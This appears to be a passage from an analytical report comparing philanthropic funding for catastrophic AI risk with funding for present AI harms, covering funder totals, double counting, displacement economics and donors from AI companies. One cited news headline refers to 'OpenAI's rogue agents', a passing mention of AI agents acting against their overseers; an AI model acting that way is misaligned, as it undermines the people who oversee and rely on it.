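Adding these figures together overstates the total, because AI safety funders pass money to one another. For example, a donor might follow Coefficient Giving's advice and give $5 million to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes some of its grants through Manifund. If the fund granted the $5 million that way, all three organisations could reasonably include it in their totals, and adding those totals would count it as $15 million.

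AI safety money often passes through more than one funder. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's appeal to other philanthropists, describes its staff advising more than 20 donors and offers to connect donors with Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving and has itself made well over a thousand small grants so far. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, draws on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and two smaller funds that also appear in lists of AI safety funders.

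Double counting probably has a modest effect on the five largest totals. Moskovitz's $29 million may already be part of Coefficient Giving's billion, and in the worst case, so is all of Longview's $200 million. Removing both would cut the 2026 total from $1.46 billion to about $1.24 billion. Manifund also judges that double counting doesn't change the overall picture much.

Public grant databases, by contrast, undercount funding. By autumn 2026 Coefficient Giving's website listed about $287 million of grants for the year in its two funds that cover AI risk and other global catastrophic risks, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August alone. The list omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, which together total at least $240 million. Staff also publish grants late and sometimes change their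 dates or categories, so totals for past years shift. One fund's figure for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

Smaller funders can be even harder to track. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly accounts. Trace, a funding database that Manifund launched in August 2026, puts the fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but itemises only 9% of it. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the database's cause labels and that the database uses guesses for donors who don't report. *Announcing Trace* gave the database's total as $2.8 billion, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. The increase doesn't represent three months of giving, because the compilers are still adding old records.

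Estimates for the whole field vary accordingly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the 2024 total at $111.2 million, but Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview alone reported about $240 million between them for that year. Coefficient Giving's appeal for donations puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion a year and estimates that this is about 20 times what AI safety and security received, which implies $450–750 million. It is odd that the highest estimate comes from an appeal for donations, since fundraisers have reason to make their field look poorly funded. Coefficient Giving may have counted policy work and kinds of security research that the others left out.

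### Public-interest AI funders

Humanity AI is the largest pledge on this side. Its ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. According to the MacArthur Foundation, each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own programmes, and some of the money goes into a pooled fund that makes grants on behalf of all ten.

The pooled fund is small so far. The coalition announced more than $18 million in May 2026, but only $8 million of that went to named organisations, according to the Ford Foundation. Ten of them, including the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million will set up AI Civics, the project to hold public meetings in libraries. Data & Society (2026), the research institute leading that project, says its share is $2 million, so the rest presumably goes to its partner, the Digital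 Public Library of America. The remaining $10 million was for a later open call, which closed to applications on 21 October 2026.

Aligned grants by Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Mozilla already count towards the coalition's $500 million total, so adding these funders' separate AI programmes would count some money twice. Their individual grants tend to be far smaller than those Coefficient Giving now makes. In August 2023 Ford gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, the group Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute. Redwood's grant, also over two years, is more than 60 times as large as the one to Gebru's institute. The comparison is a little unfair, because technical AI research requires expensive computing power and Redwood competes with AI companies for staff.

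The European AI & Society Fund also belongs in this pool. Humanity AI's total doesn't cover the fund's work, because that American coalition supports projects based in the United States. But the fund passes on other foundations' money, so adding its grants to its donors' grants counts the same money twice, a problem that also affects estimates of AI safety funding.

### What the $500 million pays for

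It is unclear how much of Humanity AI's money is new. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes the coalition as driving more than $500 million in "new investments", but a new grant can continue an old line of giving. The foundations did not divide the sum among themselves at the launch or reveal how much they had been spending on AI before.

In November 2023, ten foundations, six of which later joined Humanity AI, announced a coalition with $200 million behind it. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* described them as already having that sum "invested in this field". Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* said they were "collectively contributing" more than $200 million. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical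 AI use*, reported that they would invest at least that much. The $200 million could therefore have been past grants, present grants or a promise.

The four members of Humanity AI that weren't in the 2023 group are the Doris Duke Foundation, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Their money is the most likely to be new to the field. But Doris Duke and Mellon are best known for supporting the arts and humanities, and Lumina for education, so their grants may also be the least focused on discrimination or surveillance.

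The purposes of the first grants give a rough idea of how much money goes to work on present harms. Of the $8 million in pooled grants, about $3 million went to groups whose stated work is holding companies and governments to account, defending civil rights or investigating harms. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which is about public influence over AI in general. The other $2 million went to a foreign policy programme, a forum that includes AI companies, an arts and technology group and a project that helps colleges adopt AI.

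MacArthur divided its own $10 million in much the same way. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns on corporate power and AI, received $2 million, though for work on national security. The Pulitzer Center received $1 million for journalism about AI's effects, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000. Half the money went to broad policy and academic work at the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and New America. The remaining $1.5 million went to research on AI's effect on jobs and to Data & Society's work on public debate.

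These grants total $18 million, of which about $6.5 million, or 36%, clearly concerns present harms. A broader count that includes AI Civics, the jobs research and Data & Society's grant raises the share to 61%. This is a small sample of a $500 million programme, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, protecting artists from companies that copy their work might count as arts funding or as work against a present harm.

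The open call probably won't raise the share much. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to three of the coalition's five areas (education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities), leaving out democracy and security. The coalition's "security" area includes automated decisions about credit and lending, a standard example of algorithmic discrimination.

### The two pools year by year

| Funder | What the figures measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
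|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (2023: public AI safety grants only) | $46m | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected | Coefficient Giving; for 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Gifts and grants for all causes, mostly AI | $33m | $41m | $35m | $64m | Manifund |
| Longview | Money directed to AI safety | no figure | about $30m or less | over $60m | $200m target | Manifund |
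| Macroscopic | Grants (2026: all causes) | no figure | no figure | $30m | up to $100m | Manifund |
| Astralis | Money raised for grants | no figure | no figure | no annual figure | about $100m expected | Manifund |
| Catastrophic-risk total | Sum of the five, with some double counting | $79m | about $240m | about $475m | about $1.46bn | |
| 2023 coalition | Ten foundations' AI funding, period unstated | $200m in all | | | | Open Society Foundations |
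| Humanity AI | Five-year promise, averaged | | | began in autumn | $100m | MacArthur Foundation |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | Grants to named organisations; part of the row above | | | | $8m | Ford Foundation |
| European AI & Society Fund | Pooled grants in Europe since 2020 | no annual figure | no annual figure | no annual figure | no annual figure | |

Most of the 2026 figures are plans, and funders may fall short of them, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than twice the upper end of its estimate for its main round. If Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis managed only half of what they hoped for, the total would still be about $1.26 billion.

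### Annual spending and multi-year totals

The Humanity AI coalition has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. That is less than a third of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Comparing the coalition's five-year total with Coefficient Giving's one-year figure would wrongly suggest that present harms receive more money than AI safety.

AlgorithmWatch made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. Loi and colleagues cited $336 million without giving a period. In their source, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the figure is Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety since 2017. That was about 12% of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given to all causes over the same period. Anyone who read it as a yearly budget would overestimate 2023 spending sevenfold. The figure is now misleading for another reason, because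 Coefficient Giving can commit more than that in a month.

Coefficient Giving's totals also include grants that last several years. Redwood and Epoch AI, for example, will spend much of their money after 2026. If every grant in the catastrophic-risk pool lasted two years and paid out evenly, the field would receive half of the 2025 commitments and half of the 2026 commitments during 2026, or about $970 million. That is roughly ten times Humanity AI's yearly average. This is only an illustration, since grant lengths vary, but it shows that a field growing this fast spends much less in a year than the total of its latest commitments.

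Even after a funder signs a commitment, the money may take a long time to reach recipients. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026, according to a press report that Manifund cites. It had paid out nearly $200 million.

### What else could count

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to assign to one side. Manifund expects its "AI resilience" programme to give about $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest AI safety funder. But besides biological threats, cyberattacks and the safety of AI models, the programme covers AI's impact on young people, which includes present harms such as chatbots harming teenagers. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants, but by November it had not published a list of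 them, so outsiders can't yet divide the money between the two causes.

The OpenAI Foundation also gives to local charities. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, after a similar $50 million fund in 2025. The recipients provide community services, put on arts programmes or report local news, and may use the money to explore what AI could do for them. A count of all non-catastrophic AI philanthropy would include these grants, but an AI ethics scholar might well exclude them, since helping a charity try out AI does little for people whom AI has already harmed.

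"AI for good" projects raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders will spend $1 billion over 15 years, about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Better tools for public defenders may help poor defendants. But software for parole officers is the kind that AI ethics researchers usually investigate, so some of this money could add to the systems they investigate.

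Anthropic's plans could eventually exceed all other funding on either side. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company intends to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. It has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Olson also puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. The fund and the stake are assets, so they are comparable to Ford's $16 billion endowment rather than its annual giving. But if the OpenAI Foundation gave away 5% of its stake in a year, it would give $6.5 billion, more than four times the five funders' total for 2026.

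AI companies also employ safety researchers, and counting what they spend on them would add to the catastrophic-risk pool. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated this spending by multiplying the number of staff by the average wage, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other expenses. For four companies, the estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It predates much of the industry's growth and is surely too low now. A fair count would also include company staff who work on privacy, fraud and bias, which would add to the present-harms pool.

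Public money is even harder to assign to one side. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy and could also be counted twice. Universities study how to make AI systems more transparent and reliable, which serves both causes. The overview gives a rough guess that academic work contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruist donors did, even after a heavy discount for research that was only loosely related. An estimate that credits such work to one cause should also credit it to the other, which lowers the ratio. Without any change in charities' budgets, adding $500 million to both sides would lower it from 15 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

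Sorting money by funder misplaces some grants. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over two years for meetings where leading scientists discuss AI risks. On the other side, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track recommended $8 million in 2026, as much as Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in its first round, though some of the track's recipients may not be AI ethics groups.

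### From 8 to 1 to 40 to 1

The 15-to-1 figure comes from dividing the five catastrophic-risk funders' $1.46 billion by Humanity AI's $100 million. It counts everything the coalition supports, including education and the arts, as work on present harms.

A narrow definition would count only the grants that clearly concern present harms. If the 36% share in the early grants held for the whole $500 million, present-harms work would receive about $36 million a year and the ratio would be about 40 to 1. This comparison applies the strict test only to the public-interest money, though some of the $1.46 billion on the other side goes to animal welfare, economic data and other work that doesn't directly concern catastrophe. If a third of that $1.46 billion failed an equally strict test, the ratio would be about 27 to 1.

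Under a broad definition, the catastrophic-risk side also includes the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million and $138 million from seven smaller sources in Manifund's list, for a total of about $1.85 billion. The present-harms side also includes the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million for local charities and the $67 million a year for AI tools, for a total of about $217 million. This makes the ratio about 8.5 to 1. It would fall to about 4.5 to 1 if all of Anthropic's $200 million for the effects on jobs were counted in one year, but Olson doesn't say what period that money covers.

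The public-interest total is probably too low under the narrow definition. It leaves out the European AI & Society Fund, Open Society Foundations and other members of the 2023 coalition that didn't join Humanity AI, and it misses grants that deal with AI under another heading, such as workers' rights. But the missing grants would have to total well over $1 billion a year for the two pools to be equal. That would be surprising, because ten large foundations acting together describe a tenth of that sum as a major initiative.

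### The change since 2023

In 2023 the two sides were much closer. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $79 million. If public databases missed as much of Coefficient Giving's spending that year as they did in 2024, the true figure was nearer $155 million. The public-interest coalition announced $200 million that November, which would be $100 million a year if it covered two years, or $40 million a year if it covered five. The ratio of existential-risk funding to present-harms funding may therefore have been between slightly below 1 to 1 and about 4 to 1.

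Catastrophic-risk funding has grown between ninefold and nineteenfold in three years. Part of that growth comes from better records and newly visible funders such as Astralis, but Coefficient Giving's figures, which use the same categories throughout, rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Public-interest giving has grown much less, from between $40 million and $100 million a year to about $100 million. The coalition behind the later figure also has a wider remit.

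In 2023, annual grants provided only weak evidence for the complaint that catastrophic-risk work received far more philanthropic money than work on present harms, but by 2026 the complaint is clearly correct. The imbalance also weakens the funders' argument that catastrophic-risk work is neglected. It depends heavily on a few people, because Coefficient Giving supplies about two-thirds of the larger pool and Good Ventures remains its largest funding partner. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about AI, most of the gap could close within a few years.

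## Whether money for one side would otherwise reach the other

Whether catastrophic-risk philanthropy displaces funding for work on present AI harms depends on where each donor's money would otherwise have gone. Catastrophic-risk work could receive 15 times as much money as work on present harms without reducing the latter's funding, if the donors would otherwise have bought malaria nets or left the money in shares. The main donors' records suggest that very little of their catastrophic-risk funding would have paid for work on present AI harms. But catastrophic-risk funding is now so large that losing even a small share of it would be serious for work on present harms. People who are getting rich from AI companies may also choose differently from earlier donors.

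### A small rate and a large pool

The displacement rate, *d*, is *q* − *s*, where *q* is the share of each catastrophic-risk dollar that would otherwise have gone to present harms and *s* is the present-harms money that the same dollar attracts. (These letters replace the earlier *s* and *g*.)

Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophic-risk work receives $1 billion a year and present-harms work receives $100 million. If 5% of the catastrophic-risk money would otherwise have gone to present harms, present-harms groups lose $50 million a year, leaving them with a third less than the $150 million they would have had. The catastrophic-risk funders might never notice, since the other 95% of their money would not have gone to present harms.

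The smaller pool loses a share of its money equal to the displacement rate multiplied by the ratio of the larger pool to the smaller. In 2023 the ratio was at most about 4 to 1, so a 5% rate would have cost present-harms groups no more than a fifth of their money. At 15 to 1, the same rate costs them nearly three-quarters, or about $73 million a year. A 2023 finding that displacement was too small to matter would therefore need to be checked again now, even if the rate had stayed the same. If *s* is larger than *q*, present-harms groups instead gain from every increase in catastrophic-risk funding, and at 15 to 1 they gain a lot.

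This arithmetic applies the same rate to every dollar, which is a simplification. A donor's first million for AI safety may come from a general charity budget, while the hundredth million may come from shares the donor would otherwise have kept. The rate for the extra money in 2026 could therefore be higher or lower than for the field's early grants.

### Tornadoes and disaster appeals

Economists can't observe what a donor would have done in other circumstances, so they look for sudden events that make people give. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used tornadoes, which strike unpredictably. They combined American tax records from 2002 to 2017, grouped by ZIP code, with the paths of 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person. For people who lived in the same state as a deadly tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, they compared donations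 in years with and without one. These people had probably heard about the disaster but had not lost their homes.

Each death raised these people's total donations by about $2.2 million. The total would not have changed if households had only redivided a fixed charity budget after a disaster. Deryugina and Marx also examined charities' tax returns and found that charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path received about $740,000 more per death, while charities in the areas where the more distant donors lived had no significant loss.

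The $2.2 million estimate has a standard error of about $1.1 million, so the true increase could plausibly be close to zero or more than $4 million. The researchers also could not measure losses to charities in other states. In the working paper that preceded the 2020 version, Deryugina and Marx could reject rates of substitution above 16%, meaning that local charities lost at most 16 cents for each extra dollar that people gave. That limit is reassuring for a food bank, but it doesn't settle the dispute about AI, because 16% is more than three times the rate that halves the smaller pool in the example above. The research refutes the idea that every gift to one cause comes out of another, but present-harms groups would have reason to complain even about a rate of 3%.

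British donors behaved similarly. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied how major fundraising appeals affected donations to the charity making the appeal and to other charities. An earlier version of the study, which Deryugina and Marx describe, followed individual donors in the weeks after six appeals for international disasters between June 2009 and July 2014. The appeals increased donations to the charities that made them, and donors did not later give those charities less to compensate. Other charities received some donations sooner than usual and fewer afterwards, with no net effect over 20 weeks.

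Scharf and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. In their model, donors behave this way only if the glow from one charity can partly replace the glow from another, and the glow from giving today can partly replace the glow from giving next month. Donors therefore treat charities as substitutes to some extent, even though the other charities lost nothing overall in this case.

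Other research has found larger losses. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. These percentages apply to totals of different sizes, so they don't show how much of each new charitable dollar came from politics. Still, the result suggests that generosity doesn't always expand to meet demand. It is particularly relevant here because much work on AI harms is closer to political campaigning than to disaster relief. Many laboratory experiments have also found that a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. Nearly 80% of American households say that their disaster giving did not affect their other giving, but people may not like to admit that it did. A 2019 review that Deryugina and Marx quote called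 the evidence "decidedly mixed".

### Billionaires and endowments

Moskovitz differs from someone who sends $50 after a tornado. Deryugina told the Illinois News Bureau that the pair lacked the data to compare income groups, although the American tax data lean towards the rich, because only about 30% of households list their donations to claim a deduction, and they account for about 84% of what individuals give. Billionaires also tend to give through foundations. They can claim a deduction when they put money into the foundation, so a grant the foundation makes ten years later would not appear as a donation in the tax data.

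A household's income limits its giving, but billionaires could give away far more than they do. How much they give in a given year depends mostly on how fast they want to spend and how many good grants their staff can find. If the staff find better AI safety grants, the donor can pay for them without cancelling anything. But the money eventually runs out. Moskovitz and Tuna were early to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of one's fortune, so money they spend in 2026 won't be available in 2040. As in the British research, the main effect may be on the timing of donations.

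An endowed foundation comes closer to having a fixed budget, which the tornado study ruled out for households. Its trustees usually set each year's total grants as a share of the endowment, and programme staff divide that total. Within that budget, a new grant for AI safety replaces another grant. Displacement should therefore be common when a foundation changes its priorities but unusual when a living billionaire gives more.

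Most catastrophic-risk money comes from living billionaires, while much of the money for work on present harms comes from endowed foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Critics looking for displacement should therefore look less at the growth of Coefficient Giving and more at what the foundations that fund work on present harms have stopped funding.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna would fund instead

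Coefficient Giving's other grants are the best guide to what Moskovitz and Tuna would do with money they didn't spend on AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation has given away $7 billion, most of it from their fortune, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Global health is the obvious alternative. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion in the same year that its AI commitments passed $1 billion. Together these commitments would use up the $2 billion and leave nothing for farm animals or housing, so Coefficient Giving will probably pay out some of the money in later years.

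The global health budget grew while AI spending tripled, whereas it should have shrunk or stalled if AI safety had been taking money from it. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, a news article, reports that Coefficient Giving called the GiveWell increase a one-off surge, so AI safety and global health may compete more in later years. GiveWell could use more money. It lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from eight times its benchmark to six, which may allow about $90 million of grants this year that it would otherwise have turned down.

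A recent decision shows more directly where spare money goes. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but they don't want to profit from companies that their policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that they now donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. It had to choose a cause outside AI, so the choice doesn't show that it ranks malaria above civil rights. But the choice does suggest that Coefficient Giving thinks first of a global health charity when it has money to redirect.

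Work on present AI harms would also have trouble meeting Coefficient Giving's usual criteria. When Smith asked why the organisation didn't do more to protect American democracy, Berger replied that it spends some money on the United States, but not more, because the problem is "not as neglected" as others. Algorithmic discrimination in America is not very neglected either, since courts, civil rights groups and large foundations already work on it. The $100 million a year that Humanity AI promises is small next to catastrophic-risk funding, but it is several times the $10–15 million that philanthropy was spending on lead poisoning until recently.

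Some displacement is still possible, because without the effective altruists, Moskovitz and Tuna might have used their Facebook fortune to fund work on algorithmic bias or social media's effect on elections. The founder of eBay also made a fortune in technology, and Omidyar Network now funds work on how AI affects society. But Moskovitz and Tuna seem more likely to have given more money to fight malaria, since their foundation partnered with GiveWell long before it took AI seriously. The value of *q* for their giving is therefore probably close to zero.

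### What Tallinn would fund instead

Tallinn funds fewer causes outside AI. About $29 million of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 went to AI and $2.5 million to protection against biological threats, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rest went to causes such as longevity, fertility, forecasting and mathematics. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with an expected $2–4 million from Tallinn. It said the rounds would widen the range of causes it supports.

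None of these new rounds concerns discrimination, labour conditions or surveillance. But Tallinn does fund a Fairness Track, so he is the major catastrophic-risk donor most likely to have spent more on present harms if he had worried less about extinction. Applicants to the track are asked how AI could "empower the disempowered" and warned that it could benefit a privileged few while harming everyone else. That language could have come from an AI ethics scholar, but the grants are more mixed.

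The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that its fairness panel directed $1.8 million in 2025, less than the $2–4 million the fund had expected. The panel's largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works mainly on policy for advanced AI. FAR AI, a technical safety laboratory, received $170,000. The Cornell laboratory, the clearest example of AI ethics work on the list, received the same amount, about 9% of the total. Counting the $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation as ethics work would raise that share to about 20%.

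The 2026 grants are harder to interpret because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list doesn't show which panel recommended each one. Three recipients look closest to AI ethics: the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law with $142,000, a laboratory at Cornell with $460,000 and the Civic Machines Lab at the Technical University of Munich with $170,000. Even if the fairness panel recommended all $772,000 of that, it would be less than a tenth of the $8.02 million the panel directed that year. Other recipients might also qualify under a looser definition of AI ethics.

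These grants allow a rough estimate of *s*. The Cornell laboratory's grant was about 0.5% of the fund's 2025 recommendations, and the three 2026 recipients received about 1.2% of that year's. The fund therefore seems to direct about one cent of every dollar it recommends to present harms. But the same grants are evidence about *q*, because a donor who chooses to support fairness might have supported more of it if AI safety had not existed. For Tallinn, *s* and *q* may roughly cancel out. Coefficient Giving, which gives far more, has no comparable panel.

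### Public-interest foundations that fund AI safety

The Packard Foundation is the best example of a public-interest funder paying for work on catastrophic risk. It made two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are scientists' meetings on AI risk. The first, $300,000 in 2025, came from a budget for special initiatives. The second, $150,000 in 2026, came from the foundation's programme on democracy, rights and governance, which could also have paid for a lawsuit over a biased algorithm.

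The same programme is giving $450,000 over three years to the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank on the transition to a world with powerful AI, according to the Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc*. That subject is broad enough to include some present harms. The two 2026 grants together come to about $300,000 a year when spread over their terms. If every dollar would otherwise have gone to present harms, the loss would equal 0.3% of Humanity AI's yearly average. The more likely alternatives include grants for voting rights or local government, since many causes compete for a democracy programme's money.

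So far no one appears to have identified a foundation that closed a programme on present AI harms to pay for AI safety. Packard shows how money could still shift from one to the other. A programme officer could read about dangerous AI, find a respectable organisation that works on it and pay for the grant from a rights budget. This wouldn't require any catastrophic-risk donor to persuade anyone or withdraw funding. If ten large foundations each moved 5% of their AI grants in this way, present-harms groups would lose far more than they could plausibly have lost to Tallinn.

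Funding for catastrophic risk may also increase funding for present harms. Warnings about extinction made AI seem urgent to people who had never thought about it, including some who run foundations. Suppose such warnings explain a tenth of Humanity AI's $100 million a year. Then *s* would be $10 million divided by the roughly $475 million that catastrophic-risk funders gave in 2025, or about 2%. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for foundations' interest, and most of Humanity AI's members had cared about technology for years. But even an *s* this small would make the displacement rate negative if *q* were smaller.

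### Present-harms groups' income since 2019

If displacement had been large, present-harms groups should have had trouble raising money as catastrophic-risk funding grew. Of the groups that critics mention, Data & Society has the best public financial record. *Data & Society Research Institute*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of tax filings, gives the group's income and spending for each financial year, which ends in May.

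| Year to May | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.86m | $5.70m |
| 2020 | $6.46m | $5.68m |
| 2021 | $6.19m | $4.71m |
| 2022 | $3.29m | $5.25m |
| 2023 | $5.89m | $5.48m |
| 2024 | $5.86m | $5.94m |
| 2025 | $6.61m | $6.67m |

The institute's income was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2019. American prices rose by about a quarter over that time, so the money bought over a fifth less. This is a disappointing result for an organisation that had studied AI's social effects since 2014, given how much more attention AI received in 2025.

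However, the timing doesn't fit displacement very well. Income fell by almost half in the year to May 2022, before ChatGPT's release and the large rise in catastrophic-risk grants, and recovered as those grants increased. The fall may mostly reflect bookkeeping. American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so one big promise can make income look low in the years that follow. Spending rose in 2022, which suggests that the institute had expected the dip or could draw on its reserves.

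The other organisations' funding is harder to trace. The AI Now Institute has had tax-exempt status in its own name only since June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a commercial directory entry that has no tax return for it yet. AlgorithmWatch (2026) reports a loss of €10,026 for 2025 after a surplus of €340,658 in 2024. It roughly broke even in 2025, but a surplus or loss doesn't show whether income rose. The clearest evidence for the Algorithmic Justice League is individual grants, such as Ford's in 2023.

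Gebru's institute, DAIR, has received more foundation money than we would expect if catastrophic-risk funding were displacing it. In 2023, the Ford Foundation gave it $1.1 million over two years. Ford's *General Support* (2025) records the next grant, $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, which raised Ford's support from about $550,000 a year to about $710,000. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records another $800,000 over 22 months. Together, the two foundations were giving DAIR more than $1.1 million a year while catastrophic-risk funding was growing quickly. DAIR may have lost other donors in the same period, so these grants don't establish that its total income rose.

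European groups also had new money to apply for. The European AI & Society Fund secured more than €5 million and four new funding partners in 2024, according to its report *Our impact in 2024*. In 2025 it supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

These accounts can rule out a collapse in funding, but they can't detect a small displacement rate. Between 2023 and 2025, catastrophic-risk funding rose by about $400 million a year. At a displacement rate of 5%, present-harms groups would have lost $20 million a year, or about $330,000 each if 60 organisations shared the loss equally. Data & Society's income changed by more than that in four of the six years after 2019, for reasons with no obvious link to AI safety. Its latest accounts also end in May 2025, before the largest increases in catastrophic-risk grants.

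### Other reasons for a shortage of money

Several things could explain why a present-harms group can't raise enough money, and the choices of catastrophic-risk donors may be the most frustrating explanation but not the most important. Other crises also compete for funding. In 2025 and 2026, cuts to foreign aid left gaps in HIV treatment, family planning and malaria prevention, and GiveWell spent around $50 million in the first half of 2026 on urgent needs the cuts had created. Foundations with international programmes faced the same appeals. The European AI & Society Fund writes of "turbulent geopolitics" and gave its grantees flexible and rapid-response money to help them cope.

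American researchers have also lost public money. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants, and research on diversity and on misinformation was among its main targets. Both subjects overlap with the study of biased or deceptive AI systems. It is unclear how much of the cancelled money paid for research on AI harms, but the cuts could also affect groups that never had federal money, because university laboratories that lost grants will apply to the same foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur.

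Foundations' own strategies can hurt present-harms groups too. Four of the ten members of the 2023 coalition are not part of Humanity AI, and no published figures show whether they now spend more or less on AI. Humanity AI's $10 million open call also left out democracy and security. A group that challenges automated decisions in court could lose as much from being unable to apply for that $10 million as from a 1% displacement rate on $1 billion of catastrophic-risk money, which would also remove $10 million.

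Each of these explanations would account for roughly the same pattern as displacement, in which groups' income grows slowly while public interest in AI soars. Better evidence would have to come from the funders. A rejection letter citing a new focus on extreme risks, or board minutes comparing the two causes, would show displacement directly. Without such records, the federal cuts and the foundations' changed priorities are the more convincing explanations, because those funders definitely supported this kind of work before and nobody has shown that Coefficient Giving did.

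### New donors from AI companies

Most of this evidence concerns donors who chose their causes years ago, but the next large donors may not have chosen yet. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe forecast that AI companies would soon create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. According to TNW, that figure combines the assets of the OpenAI Foundation with those of Anthropic's founders and employees. If they gave away 10% a year, they would spend about $37 billion. Berger, rounding up to about $40 billion, told Smith that this would equal four or five Gates Foundations but less than a tenth of all American giving.

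The forecast depends heavily on share prices and on how quickly people give. Ransohoff's estimate approaches $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations double and donors give faster, but it would shrink if valuations fell. Part of the wealth has since become easier to sell. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. The 5% stake that Anthropic intends for a public benefit fund would have been worth less than $75 billion at the low point and about $108 billion on 4 December.

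Unlike Moskovitz in 2015, an Anthropic engineer with $20 million to give away already knows a lot about AI and may have friends who work on preventing catastrophes, which makes AI safety a likely choice. But the engineer has probably also read about chatbots that harm teenagers or software that discriminates, and might think it fair to spend the money on damage the industry has done. The two causes are real alternatives for this donor, as they seldom were for Moskovitz and his wife, who cared about malaria. The value of *q* could therefore be much higher among new donors than among earlier ones, and advice could have more effect on where the money goes.

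Catastrophic-risk funders are better prepared to give that advice. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director in October 2026 to expand its advice to major philanthropists. Longview already advises people who give at least $1 million a year. Berger says that Coefficient Giving is not "the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody can predict what Anthropic's shareholders will do, because they are individuals. Many of them will want to hear from more than one adviser. But if most of the advisers they meet rank causes by scale and neglectedness, present harms will start at a disadvantage.

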